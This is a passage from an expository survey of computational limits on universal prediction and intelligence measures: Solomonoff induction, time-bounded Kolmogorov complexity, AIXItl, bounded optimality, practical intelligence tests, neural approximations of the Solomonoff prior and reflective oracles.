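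Suppose that efficient algorithms can recover s at most once in a million attempts. An efficient predictor must give the correct s an average probability of at most one in a million, because otherwise drawing bits from its predictions would invert f more often than that. It therefore loses at least about 20 bits more than the source in each round, or 20,000 after a thousand rounds, so no efficient algorithm can approximate the mixture's predictions on this source.

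The difficulty of computing K^t(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, also depends on whether one-way functions exist. Trying all programs computes it in exponential time. Liu and Pass (2020) prove in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard on average, meaning that for some fixed polynomial q, every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/q(n) of n-bit strings for all large n. The theorem holds for every polynomial time limit t(n) of at least (1 + ε)n.

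One direction of the proof uses a function that takes a number ℓ and a long string, runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ together with the result. Anyone who could reliably invert this function could find K^t(x) by looking for a program of length 1 that outputs x, then one of length 2, and so on until they found one. So if K^t is hard to compute, the function is hard to invert.

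The other direction uses pseudorandom generators, which exist if one-way functions do. A generator might expand a random 1,000-bit seed into 2,000 bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. The output has a fast program only slightly longer than the seed, while nearly all 2,000-bit strings have no program much shorter than themselves. An efficient algorithm that always computed K^t correctly would therefore distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses.

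An algorithm that sometimes errs might be wrong on all of the generator's outputs, since these make up a tiny fraction of all strings. Liu and Pass therefore construct a generator that adds only a few bits to the seed and preserves almost all of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are common enough that an algorithm with a low error rate must be right about many of them.

Even when K^t is hard to compute on average, its typical value is easy to guess. For most strings it is close to the string's length, so an algorithm that always answers with the length is nearly right, but that algorithm fails on strings that have hidden structure. According to *The program is still there* (2026), if one-way functions exist, there are strings of N bits that have fast programs of about √N bits, but for which no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program of N/2 bits.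 If N is a million, a program of about 1,000 bits exists, but an efficient search will almost certainly not find one of 500,000.

### Could prediction be easy after all?

Impagliazzo and Levin suggested in 1990 that one-way functions are the only obstacle to efficient universal prediction. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, developed this idea for average-case prediction. In their setting, a short, fast program generates a random machine, which then generates the data. An efficient algorithm can predict the data from most machines produced this way if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

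A method that predicts well on average can still fail on unusual machines. In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) study what is needed to predict data from every machine that runs within t steps, as a bounded version of Solomonoff's theory should. They assume that an efficient algorithm can estimate the time-bounded complexity of every string x, giving a value between K(x) and slightly more than K^t(x). Under this assumption, a single algorithm can predict the data from every such machine in time polynomial in t. If the algorithm knows the total number of observations in advance and may fail in a small fixed share of rounds, it needs a number of observations proportional to s/ε², where s is the length of the machine's description and ε is the permitted error in the probabilities. Even an algorithm with unlimited time needs that many, up to a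 constant factor.

The proof has to establish a property that can fail under time limits. Without limits, the complexity of a pair roughly equals the complexity of one member plus that of the other given the first, whichever member is taken first. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) recounts a result from the 1990s that this symmetry fails for time-bounded complexity if one-way functions exist. Given s, a short fast program prints f(s). Given f(s), a short fast program for s can't generally exist, because if ten bits were enough, one could invert f by trying all 1,024 possibilities. For randomized programs, *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024) shows that one-way functions exist if and only if the symmetry fails on average. A predictor that works through a sequence one symbol at a time needs the complexities of the parts to add up, which Hirahara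 and Nanashima prove under their assumption.

They also prove, without any unproved assumption, that there is a family of polynomial-time predictors with the following property. If any efficient algorithm can predict the next bits of a source to a fixed accuracy, some member of the family can too. This does not contradict Putnam's argument, because the family has a separate member for each exponent in the polynomial limit. The sequence that defeats one member takes longer to compute, and a member with a higher exponent may predict it. A user still has to choose the exponent, as with Vovk's limits. They also warn that the algorithm may be too slow in practice.

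Quantum computers might not make universal prediction feasible. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) proves that if "one-way puzzles" (a quantum counterpart of one-way functions) exist, no efficient quantum algorithm can predict quantum data on average with polynomially many observations.

Some tasks need only samples from the universal distribution. In the setting that Voitovych and colleagues study, a learner sees a series of items and must label each as 0 or 1 according to a fixed rule from a known class, but does not have to predict the items themselves. Their algorithm uses samples from the universal distribution to simulate possible items, so it works for every process that generates items within the time limit. The class must have a small VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of items that its rules can label in every possible way. The learner also needs a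 subroutine that finds a rule consistent with given labels.

Up to a constant factor, the efficient algorithm makes at most d log T + d · k² · 2ᵏ errors on T items, where k is the complexity of the process that generates them. With exponential time, k could replace k² · 2ᵏ. For a process of ten bits, the two terms are about 10 and 100,000, and each additional bit more than doubles the larger one.

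Kosoy's bounded measure depends on similar assumptions. The puzzle with 1,000 button presses gives a high g only if there is no fast way to solve it. If P = NP, an efficient algorithm could solve every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. If it solved this one in 1,000³ steps, the search would add only 30 bits to the planner's penalty, compared with 1,000 for brute force, and g would fall from about 750 to about 330. Most researchers expect P and NP to differ, but nobody has proved it. The unbounded definition doesn't need such an assumption for the guessing game, because a diagonal argument proves that no program plays it optimally.

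### The choice of machine and prices

The choice of universal machine matters more when a prior penalizes running time. Changing the machine shifts K by at most a constant, but one machine may need the square of the number of steps that another needs. Program A's 2⁴⁰ steps then become 2⁸⁰, which raises its penalty by 40 bits. For a program of 2⁴⁰⁰ steps the increase is 400 bits, so no constant bounds the increase for every program. Changing the machine may therefore change how two particular hypotheses rank, but the results about polynomial time still hold, because the square of a polynomial is also a polynomial and its logarithm is still proportional to log n.

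The ranking also depends on how heavily the prior penalizes running time. If each factor of two in running time adds c bits to a program's penalty, program A's total is 100 + 40c bits and program B's is 120 + 10c. A ranks higher if c is below 2/3, and B ranks higher above that. Kosoy's definition leaves up to four such penalty rates unspecified. The Solomonoff prior sets c to zero, but then no program can determine how much weight belongs to programs that are still running.

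Penalizing hypotheses for the computation they use can make the prior computable, but it doesn't make it practical. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* observes that priors with resource limits, such as the speed prior, typically lead to agents that are computable but still intractable. Priors that allow efficient planning are much narrower, such as a prior over Markov decision processes with few states, which are environments where the current state contains everything relevant to the future. Efficient algorithms for these environments usually assume that the agent can recover from every action. Without that assumption, even approximating the best policy for a small number of deterministic hypotheses is NP-hard, so an efficient method would imply P = NP. These narrower priors also usually do not favour simple hypotheses, and they cover too few environments to describe the real world.

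Whether penalizing computation time harms prediction depends on the process that generates the data. Voitovych and colleagues appeal to the extended Church–Turing thesis, according to which efficient programs can simulate every natural process. If the thesis is true, the extra loss of a prior like S_Kt on any natural process grows only with log n. Some quantum processes may be exceptions, because ordinary computers may need exponential time to simulate them. The guarantees for the speed priors would then not apply to these processes, but the Solomonoff prior would still learn to predict them as long as their probabilities are computable.

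## Definitions and tests that limit the agent's computation

Under Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent's score does not depend on how long it takes to compute its actions. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, object that this makes intelligent systems look easier to build than they are, since a search through every possibility might count as intelligent. A prior that gives less weight to hypotheses requiring more computation does not address this objection, because it does not penalize the agent for the computation it uses to reason about those hypotheses.

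### AIXItl

AIXItl is Hutter's computable version of AIXI, named after a limit t on computing time per cycle and a limit l on program length. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he first tries restricting the Solomonoff prior to environments within these limits and planning by brute force. In chess, this guarantees only that the agent plays as well as players who search every continuation in the time allowed, and they play very poorly.

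He therefore limits the candidate policies instead. A candidate is a program that outputs an action in each cycle together with a claim, which is a number for the total reward it will earn from then on. AIXItl follows the candidate with the highest claim. A worthless program could win every time by claiming an enormous reward, so AIXItl admits only programs whose claims are provably never too high. On every history, the claim may not exceed the expected reward of following that program under the full Solomonoff prior ξ. The procedure is as follows:

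1. Write out every string of a chosen length l_P and check whether it is a proof, in a fixed formal logic, that some program's claims are never too high. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard all programs longer than l bits.
3. Run every remaining program on the history so far. If a program has not answered after t steps, stop it and set its claim to 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, receive the next observation and reward, and return to step 3.

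Such programs exist because ξ is lower semicomputable. A candidate can approximate the best achievable reward from below, stop after a fixed number of steps and output the total so far as its claimed value. This value is never too high, and with enough steps it comes arbitrarily close to the best possible value.

Hutter proves that, on every history, AIXItl's claim is at least as high as that of any program that is up to l bits long, answers within t steps and has a proof of up to l_P bits. The theorem compares claims, which can differ from the rewards the programs would earn. Suppose one candidate proposes the left button and claims 0.3, although following it would earn 0.9, while another proposes the right button and correctly claims 0.8. AIXItl presses the right button because that candidate's claim is higher. Hutter doubts that finding good actions is ever fully separate from justifying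 them, but he concedes that the justification may not translate into a bound on reward within a reasonable time. Candidates must also be able to continue plans that other candidates started, which he compares to taking over another player's game of chess.

Each cycle takes on the order of 2ˡ · t steps. For l = 100, this is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ · t steps. If t is a million steps, a computer performing a billion steps per second needs about 4 × 10¹⁹ years per cycle. Checking the proofs beforehand takes on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, or about 10³⁰⁷ for proofs of 1,000 bits. Hutter mentions a construction that avoids the factor 2ˡ, but its fixed computation time is even longer.

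He uses encryption to show that AIXI ignores the computation a task requires. A public key determines the prime factors that decrypt a message, so AIXI can read the message once it has learned the short rule for decryption, however long the factors take to find. AIXItl needs either a candidate program that can decrypt the message within t steps or enough set-up time to find the factors in advance.

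AIXItl's optimality claim limits the computation of the rival policies, the third of the four places where a definition can set a limit. The environments remain unrestricted, since every claim refers to ξ. AIXItl runs about 2ˡ times longer than its rivals, so it is not the best program at its own speed, and Hutter notes that a program at least as intelligent as all others of its speed may not exist. He expects AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as t, l and l_P grow. Its score on Υ would then presumably approach the maximum, but he gives no proof.

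### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define the ideal agent as a program for a particular machine. For a machine M and a set E of environments with given probabilities, the bounded-optimal program is

p* = the program p that maximises V(p, M, E) among all programs that run on M,

where V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs p. A perfectly rational agent, by contrast, maximises expected utility over all possible rules for acting, including those that no machine can follow in time.

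A chess program that searches every line to the end would eventually find the best move, but under tournament rules it would lose on time long before then. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected result against a given group of opponents under those rules. Any program that does is bounded-optimal, although nobody has identified one.

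Russell and Subramanian argue that if an agent had to choose the best way to deliberate before each decision, that choice would also take computation and would often be harder than the original decision. Comparing whole programs avoids this regress, because every computation a program performs, including any about how to deliberate, already affects when it acts.

"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) first proves results for agents that select from ready-made decision rules. Suppose three rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a deadline of 3 seconds, the best program runs the first rule. With 6 seconds it runs the second, and with 8 seconds the third. If the deadline is uncertain, running several rules in turn can be better, because the agent can use an earlier answer if time runs out before the next rule finishes. In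 a model of a mail sorter that must read each address before the next letter arrives, the best sequence of rules performed about 7 per cent better than the best single rule at six letters a minute, on the same hardware.

Bounded optimality limits the agent's computation and lets the designer choose the environments. If the designer chose all computable environments, with Legg and Hutter's rewards and weights, a program's score V would equal its policy's universal intelligence Υ. The best program's score would approach AIXI's as the machine M gained speed and memory, because M could eventually store and consult any finite table of AIXI's actions.

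### How the ranking changes with the time budget

Two hypothetical programs answer puzzles. A puzzle of size n has 2ⁿ options, one of which is best, and n is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 20. The table program has stored the answers to 40 per cent of the puzzles of each size. It takes 20 steps to look up an answer and gives none for puzzles it hasn't stored. The search program compares all the options, taking 10 steps for each, and answers only when it has finished. A correct answer within the time limit earns 1, and anything else earns 0.

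| Steps allowed per puzzle | Table program | Search program |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| No limit | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The table program is ahead at budgets below 2,560 steps, the two tie at 2,560, and the search program is ahead from 5,120 steps onwards.

Without a time limit, only the last row counts. That would mislead someone whose machine allows 1,000 steps per puzzle, because the table program is the better choice on that machine. An explicit time limit makes the ranking apply to that machine, but each limit has its own ranking. A memory limit adds further rankings, since a small enough one leaves no room for the stored answers. Someone has to choose these limits, as with the universal machine for Υ.

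Russell and Subramanian show that a single program can nevertheless do well under every deadline if it runs on a faster machine. This program runs the best program for a deadline of one time unit, then the best for two units, then four, eight and so on, and keeps the best answer found so far. Suppose the deadline turns out to be d. The first power of two that is at least d is less than 2d, and the runs up to and including that one take less than 4d in total. A machine four times as fast completes them before the deadline, so the answer is at least as good as that of the best program for d on the original machine.

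This follows the practice of complexity theory, which usually ignores constant factors in running time. It helps a designer who does not know the deadline, but it does not determine which of two existing agents is more intelligent. In the puzzle example, the agents' ranking still changes with the computation limit.

### Dividing by the computation used

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel divides by computation instead of capping it. His *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) defines an agent's pragmatic general intelligence as its expected success at achieving goals in environments, given a probability distribution over both. Efficient pragmatic general intelligence normalises this success by the computation used. If agent π uses a fixed amount Q of computation on each goal g in each environment μ, the formula has the form

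Σ ν(μ) · w(g, μ) · V(π, μ, g) / Q(π, μ, g), summed over environments μ and goals g,

where ν and w are the weights of environments and goals, and V is the agent's expected success.

In the puzzle example, the table program scores 0.4/20, or 0.02. The search program scores 0.005 even without a deadline, because a correct answer to a puzzle of size n counts as 1/(10 · 2ⁿ). Division therefore restores a single ranking, with the table program ahead under every deadline that allows a lookup. But it also lets a program that answers a few easy questions with almost no computation outrank one that can answer everything. As in Legg and Hutter's remark about the rat, people do not usually call one agent more intelligent than another merely because it achieves more for its size.

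Unlike Legg and Hutter, Goertzel wanted a measure suited to people and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialised for particular goals and environments. He later said that his definition allows measures of complexity other than the one in the Solomonoff prior. Dividing by Q lowers an agent's score according to the computation it uses. Without that division, the measure is pragmatic general intelligence, which equals Legg and Hutter's Υ only if it uses their weights and every goal is to collect the environment's rewards.

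### Agents that are part of the environment

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed space-time embedded intelligence in 2012. According to *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014), they wanted a more realistic framework than AIXI's, which assumes perfect memory and vast computing resources and does not allow the agent to modify itself. In their framework, the environment runs the agent and can change it. At each step it produces the agent's next version, which may have a new program and new hardware. Using the terms explained in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the value of a history of agents is

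V(π₁…πₜ) = Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | π₁…πₜ) · [ γₜ₊₁ · u(π₁…πₜ₊₁) + V(π₁…πₜ₊₁) ],

summed over all possible next agents πₜ₊₁. Here ρ is the probability that the environment produces that agent, u is the utility of the history, and γₜ₊₁ is the discount for step t + 1. The best agent is the starting program π₁ with the highest value among all programs of up to a chosen length.

Orseau and Ring explicitly cap only the length of the first program. They need this cap because the best starting program might be infinitely long if nothing is known about the environment. The definition has no separate time or memory budget because those limits are part of ρ. If an agent has only 1,000 steps before a puzzle disappears, the table program from the earlier example has a higher value than the search program.

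However, using the definition requires knowing ρ, and Orseau and Ring acknowledge that we know little about it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that the framework provides no way to calculate ρ because it makes no assumption about how the agent observes its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) grants that the framework seems to capture every problem that arises from an agent being part of its environment, but doubts that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Removing the length limit would not make V equivalent to Υ, because V concerns the universe that ρ describes, while Υ is a weighted sum over all computable environments.

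*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* also discusses reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses include machines with access to a special oracle. This puts the agent at the same level of uncomputability as its environments, so its hypotheses can include agents like itself. The agent still has no limit on computation, and according to the paper, it is unclear how the model would treat an agent that improves itself.

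### The Algorithmic IQ test

Ordinary IQ tests are a poor way to compare machines. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs that scored about as well as a person on such tests, according to *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011). Two early projects therefore tried to build practical tests from the theory behind Υ.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimate Υ by random sampling. They call the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ:

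AIQ(π) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N)/N,

where Rᵢ is the reward that agent π earns in the ith sampled environment. They generate each environment by choosing the bits of a program at random, as in the construction of the Solomonoff prior. The formula needs no weights because short programs already come up more often.

Sampling also avoids calculating complexities. In the earlier C-test, test-takers give the next letter in series such as a, d, g, j, and the difficulty of each series is measured with Levin's Kt. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for that test required running more than two trillion programs.

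Legg and Veness use environments that are programs in BF, a language with eight instructions for reading and changing symbols on a tape. In each cycle, the program receives the agent's actions and outputs an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. They add an instruction that writes a random symbol, remove pointless code, and discard programs that have no instruction for reading input or no instruction for writing output. The first bit of each program determines whether its rewards change sign, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of 0.

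Some sampled programs never respond, so Legg and Veness allow each program 1,000 steps per cycle and discard any that exceed this limit. About 90 per cent of the programs stay within the limit, which does not apply to the agent.

They tested six agents, using 10,000 samples for all but the slowest. With 100,000 cycles per environment, the agents ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

- Random, which chooses actions at random and scored 0.
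- Freq, which usually takes the action with the highest average reward so far and ignores its observations.
- Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ), three versions of a standard method that learns the value of each action in each situation.
- MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI.

This was the expected order. Shorter trials lowered the scores. They also changed MC-AIXI's rank, apparently because its complex model learns slowly, but the other agents kept their order. More search before each action consistently raised MC-AIXI's score. Letting its model use more of the recent history seemed not to raise the score further beyond a depth of 8, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

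The AIQ limits the environments and the evaluator. With more samples, the score approaches the agent's average reward over all environments that pass the filters. Raising the 1,000-step limit admits slower environments, although Legg and Veness saw no measurable effect when they tried it. Even without limits on samples and steps, the score would be a variant of Υ for one universal machine. The AIQ's trials have a fixed length and bound the reward in each cycle, whereas Legg and Hutter's have no fixed length and bound the total reward. A finite sample misses most of the rare environments. An environment with a probability of one in a million has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing among 10,000 samples.

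Legg and Veness consider dependence on the universal machine perhaps the most worrying problem for Υ. Their results were similar with 2, 10 or 20 tape symbols and when they swapped the positions of the reward and observation. These are all minor changes to one machine, which they describe as a single data point. It supports Legg and Hutter's expectation that simple, natural machines give sensible rankings, but it cannot show how much the rankings from two very different machines would differ.

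### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe think that Υ gives too much weight to trivial environments. They estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of up to 4 bits have about 95 per cent of the total weight, so a genius who was bad at simple things would score poorly. They propose a test that adapts to the agent and measures it better the longer the test runs, though an examiner can stop it at any time.

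They measure an environment's complexity by a variant of Kt that charges for its longest response time. To make this computable, they consider only a fixed number of interactions. They also require that the agent can always still affect its rewards, which range from −1 to 1, and that random actions earn 0 on average. The test starts at complexity level 1 with a time of one microsecond per environment, then repeats four steps:

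1. Choose an unused environment at the current level of complexity. If none is left, raise the level by 1 and look again.
2. Let the agent interact with it until the time is up, and calculate the average reward r.
3. Multiply the complexity level by 1 + r/2, so that success leads to harder environments and failure to easier ones.
4. Increase the time for the next environment by half.

The final score is the average of r over all the environments used. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe guard against two ways of cheating. An agent might act at random until its average is positive and then stop, so they disregard more of its latest rewards the longer it is idle. It might also fail slightly on purpose to return to easy environments, so the difficulty level changes in proportion to the reward, and a slight failure lowers it only slightly.

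The procedure favors fast agents. After 35 rounds, which take about three seconds, each environment lasts about a second and a half. Suppose a person is too slow to act before then and averages 0.5 in each of the next ten rounds. The person's score after 45 rounds, or nearly three minutes, is 5/45, or about 0.11. A machine that earned 0.5 from the first microsecond would score 0.5. The difference shrinks as the test continues, because the rounds in which the person could not act make up a smaller share of the total. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe a version that counts interactions instead of time, which removes the advantage of speed.

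The timed test limits the environments' response times, the agent's time and the evaluator's work. Its score does not tend to Υ as the test time grows, because an agent that keeps succeeding meets increasingly complex environments. The test's average counts all of these equally, while Υ gives nearly all the weight to simple ones. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue that complex environments often look simple to an agent, since it explores only a small part of each, so a capable agent should continue to earn positive rewards. They leave open whether this is enough to keep the score above zero in the limit.

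Their figures for people and machines are predictions, and they do not know how long a person or an ape would need for a reliable result. Legg and Veness describe an early trial of a related test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues (2011), in which people did no better than a simple Q-learning program. The environments had only 3, 6 or 9 states and did not come from a universal machine. Legg and Veness suspect that the simple random patterns in these environments suited algorithms better than people, so the result may reflect the environments more than the relative intelligence of people and Q-learning.

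## What an uncomputable standard can be used for

Solomonoff argued that a complete prior, meaning one that can discover any regularity a program can describe, has to be uncomputable. Putnam's construction shows why by producing, for any computable prior, a regularity that the prior misses. Solomonoff still expected the complete prior to be useful, and Sterkenburg reports that in 1997 he suggested it could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for systems that learn from data. Kosoy likewise describes AIXI as a useful toy model with a major limitation. Sterkenburg compares this attitude to ideal epistemology, which looks for norms of rationality that real reasoners cannot satisfy but might approximate.

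### Theorems and rankings

A theorem about the prior requires only that the prior exists. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach conceded that nobody can prove induction will work, but argued that it succeeds if any method does. Sterkenburg shows that the mixture of all computable measures has this property. On every sequence, including uncomputable ones, its total log loss exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most a constant. The mixture therefore predicts the data well if some program does. But the mixture is not itself a program, so anyone who can use only programs cannot use it.

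Kosoy does not recommend a method in the unbounded definition, so it avoids this problem. The proof that no program plays the guessing game optimally does not require calculating any probabilities.

The prior is less useful for ranking predictors. Suppose two programs lose 700 and 900 bits on the same data, and M loses 650. Their excess losses are 50 and 250 bits, but the 200-bit difference would be the same whatever M's loss was, so the ranking doesn't depend on M. M's loss would show how much room for improvement remains, but a program can only approximate it from above. A better approximation can reveal more room than there seemed to be, but no general method can confirm that little is left. The prior does affect rankings by Υ, because it weights the environments.

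### Neth's dilemma

Anyone who wants practical guidance from the prior has to approximate it. Neth argues that this undermines a common defence of the prior:

1. The Solomonoff prior depends on the universal machine. Defenders reply that the choice stops mattering in the long run, because any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other and therefore come to agree with probability one.
2. No program can compute the prior. Defenders reply that programs can approximate it.
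3. A usable approximation is a computable probability measure. It has to give an answer in finite time, and its probabilities have to add up, because otherwise a bookmaker could offer its user a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.
4. By Putnam's argument, every computable measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence.
5. Two approximations can rule out different sequences, so they need not come to agree. If one gives positive probability to something that the other rules out, it must also give some probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they see the same data.
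6. One could require all approximations to rule out the same sequences. They would then share an assumption that goes beyond computability, which the Solomonoff prior was designed to avoid.

Defenders therefore have to give up either universal convergence or practical guidance.

The toy machine with five programs can illustrate the disagreement. Approximation A ignores all programs longer than three bits. Approximation B accepts programs of any length but allows them only one step per printed bit. Suppose that the program for 101010… needs two steps per bit and the others need one. A then lacks the program for 110110…, and B lacks the program for 101010…. After nine bits, they give the correct next bit these probabilities:

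| Data so far | Full prior | Approximation A | Approximation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110110110 | 0.998 | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| 101010101 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 | 0.5 |

If either pattern continues, one approximation becomes almost certain of every bit while the other keeps giving it a probability of 0.5. Higher limits would remove this disagreement because the machine has only five programs. On a universal machine, approximations with higher limits could still disagree on other sequences.

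One reply is to mix the two approximations half and half. The mixture is computable, and its total loss is at most one bit more than the better approximation's. The same method works for any finite number of approximations, but not for all of them, because no computable mixture learns to predict every computable sequence.

A defender could also say that the uncomputable prior represents her real beliefs and that its approximations are just tools for reporting them. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold such a prior, since such an agent can presumably represent and act on only a computable one.

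Subjective Bayesians can accept the dilemma because they already see a prior as an expression of personal assumptions and don't expect everyone to converge. The dilemma is mainly a problem for the claim that the Solomonoff prior is both universal and a practical guide. It doesn't affect theorems or definitions that use the prior without approximating it.

### Neural networks trained on random programs

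In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to approximate the prior, M. They relied on the ease of sampling from M by running random programs, even though no program can compute its probabilities. A network with the lowest possible average log loss on such samples would have to match the probabilities of the distribution that generated them.

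Grau-Moya and colleagues limited each program to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 symbols of output. They prove that as such limits and the number of samples grow, the frequencies in the data converge to the Solomonoff prior. A network's predictions would also converge if the network could represent these frequencies and training could find them, but they call this assumption unrealistic.

The programs were in a variant of BF, the language Legg and Veness used for their intelligence test. Choosing instructions with unequal probabilities produced 137 times as many interesting programs, and a theorem like Sterkenburg's shows that the result is still a Solomonoff prior. The networks included transformers, the architecture of large language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. Each network trained on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences.

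Larger networks generally predicted the programs' output better, and the output of longer programs was harder to predict. Since nobody can compute the ideal loss, Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper bound on it, calculated from shortened versions of the programs that generated the data. All the networks had a lower loss than this bound without seeing the programs, but the bound is loose, so this does not show that they came close to the ideal.

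In a second experiment, the networks trained on random sources in which the next bit depends on a varying number of preceding bits. A known algorithm makes the best possible predictions for these sources, so the experiment had an exact standard. The largest transformers and LSTMs predicted as well as this algorithm. On sequences four times as long as those in training, the LSTMs still predicted well but the transformers did not.

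Transformers trained on random programs also became slightly more accurate at 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal. Putnam's argument implies that no such network can be universal, because each is a computable predictor.

### What an approximation can lose

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study how much prediction error imperfect training can add to a network. Let η be the network's expected extra log loss compared with the exact mixture, on data drawn from the mixture. They prove that if environments are drawn from the prior, total squared error increases by at most 0.7η on average. In a single environment of weight w, however, the increase can be as large as η/w, up to a constant factor.

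A network can have a good average score and still fail completely in a rare environment. Suppose one environment always begins with a string that has probability 2⁻³⁰ under the mixture. The network predicts exactly as the mixture does, except that after this string it assigns equal probabilities to 0 and 1 for the next million bits. This adds at most a million times 2⁻³⁰, or about 0.001 bits, to its average loss. But in that environment the network learns nothing for a million bits, while the exact mixture may already be predicting almost perfectly.

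These results assume that η is finite. No computable predictor can meet this condition for the Solomonoff prior over infinite sequences, because it would have to give every computable sequence a positive probability. The results therefore apply to real networks only for sequences of a fixed length.

The choice of universal machine matters here too. If the complexities on two machines differ by at most c bits, the bound for a network trained on one machine's prior and tested on the other's contains the term 4ᶜη, up to a constant factor. When c is 10, 4ᶜ is about a million.

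Li and Teng recommend adding examples of important tasks to the training data. If these examples make up a fraction λ of the data, the corresponding term for those tasks is η/λ, no matter how rare the tasks are under the original prior.

### Sterkenburg's doubts about the gold standard

Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that the ability of large language models to learn from examples in their input may be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg objects that this kind of description is empty, because for any computable predictor one can choose a universal machine and limits on its programs that make the predictor count as an approximation. The history of machine learning would therefore fit this description whatever methods researchers had developed.

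This objection applies to treating the success of Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments as evidence that neural networks in general approach a universal ideal. The experiments themselves avoid it because they fix the machine and the limits, which gives the networks a definite distribution to match.

Sterkenburg also doubts that the ideal gives researchers useful advice. It gives no guidance on which universal machine to use or which approximation will work better in the near future, and every approximation loses the universal reliability that made the prior attractive. The only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks researchers should instead study the assumptions their methods inevitably rest on, and ask which data those assumptions suit.

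Grau-Moya and colleagues partly agree. They note that random programs may give little probability to the tasks people care about, and they propose changing the distribution over programs to favour those tasks. Their theorem guarantees that the result is still a Solomonoff prior, but it gives no reason to favour one distribution over another. As Sterkenburg argues, that choice depends on what people want to predict.

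Sterkenburg makes a similar point about work by Mingard and colleagues, who gave neural networks random parameters and looked at which functions they computed. The networks were far more likely to compute functions that a standard compression algorithm can describe briefly. Sterkenburg considers this a possibly significant finding about the networks, but sees no use in calling this bias a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity.

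*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good compression is weak evidence of Solomonoff induction. A standard compressor finds statistical patterns, such as symbols that occur unusually often. It can hardly shorten the binary digits of π, which show no obvious statistical pattern, although a short program can generate them all. A network may implement real algorithms, but a low log loss alone does not show that it weights programs by their length.

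### When AIXI meets another AIXI

AIXI assumes that its environment is lower semicomputable, but an environment that contains a second AIXI is not. Suppose the environment passes each agent's actions to the other as percepts. If it were lower semicomputable, a program could approximate from below the probability of each action the second AIXI might take. The action it actually takes has probability 1 and the others have probability 0, so the program could identify that action by waiting until one estimate passed 1/2. This would compute AIXI's actions, which is impossible.

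The dominance bound therefore does not guarantee that AIXI learns to predict an agent like itself. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) observe in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and that two agents cannot each be more powerful than the other.

In 1993 the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer studied infinitely repeated games in which each player plays optimally given its beliefs. They proved that the players approach a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, if each gives the others' actual strategies some positive probability. They called this positive probability a grain of truth. The difficulty is finding a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

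Leike and colleagues give a small example using the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. They consider a class of strategies in which strategy t cooperates until round t or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The class also includes a strategy that defects only after the other player has. A player who believes that the opponent uses a strategy from this class should cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon, then defect. This response is also in the class. If the class is expanded to include tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be in the class.

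### How reflective oracles help

A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does machine T output 1 with probability greater than p?" T may consult the same oracle. If the probability of a 1 is above p, the oracle must answer yes. If the probability of a 0 is above 1 − p, it must answer no. Otherwise, it may give either answer or choose at random.

Without this freedom, such an oracle could not exist. Consider a machine that queries the oracle on whether the machine will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2. It then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong, and so would one that always answered no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules allow any answer in that case.

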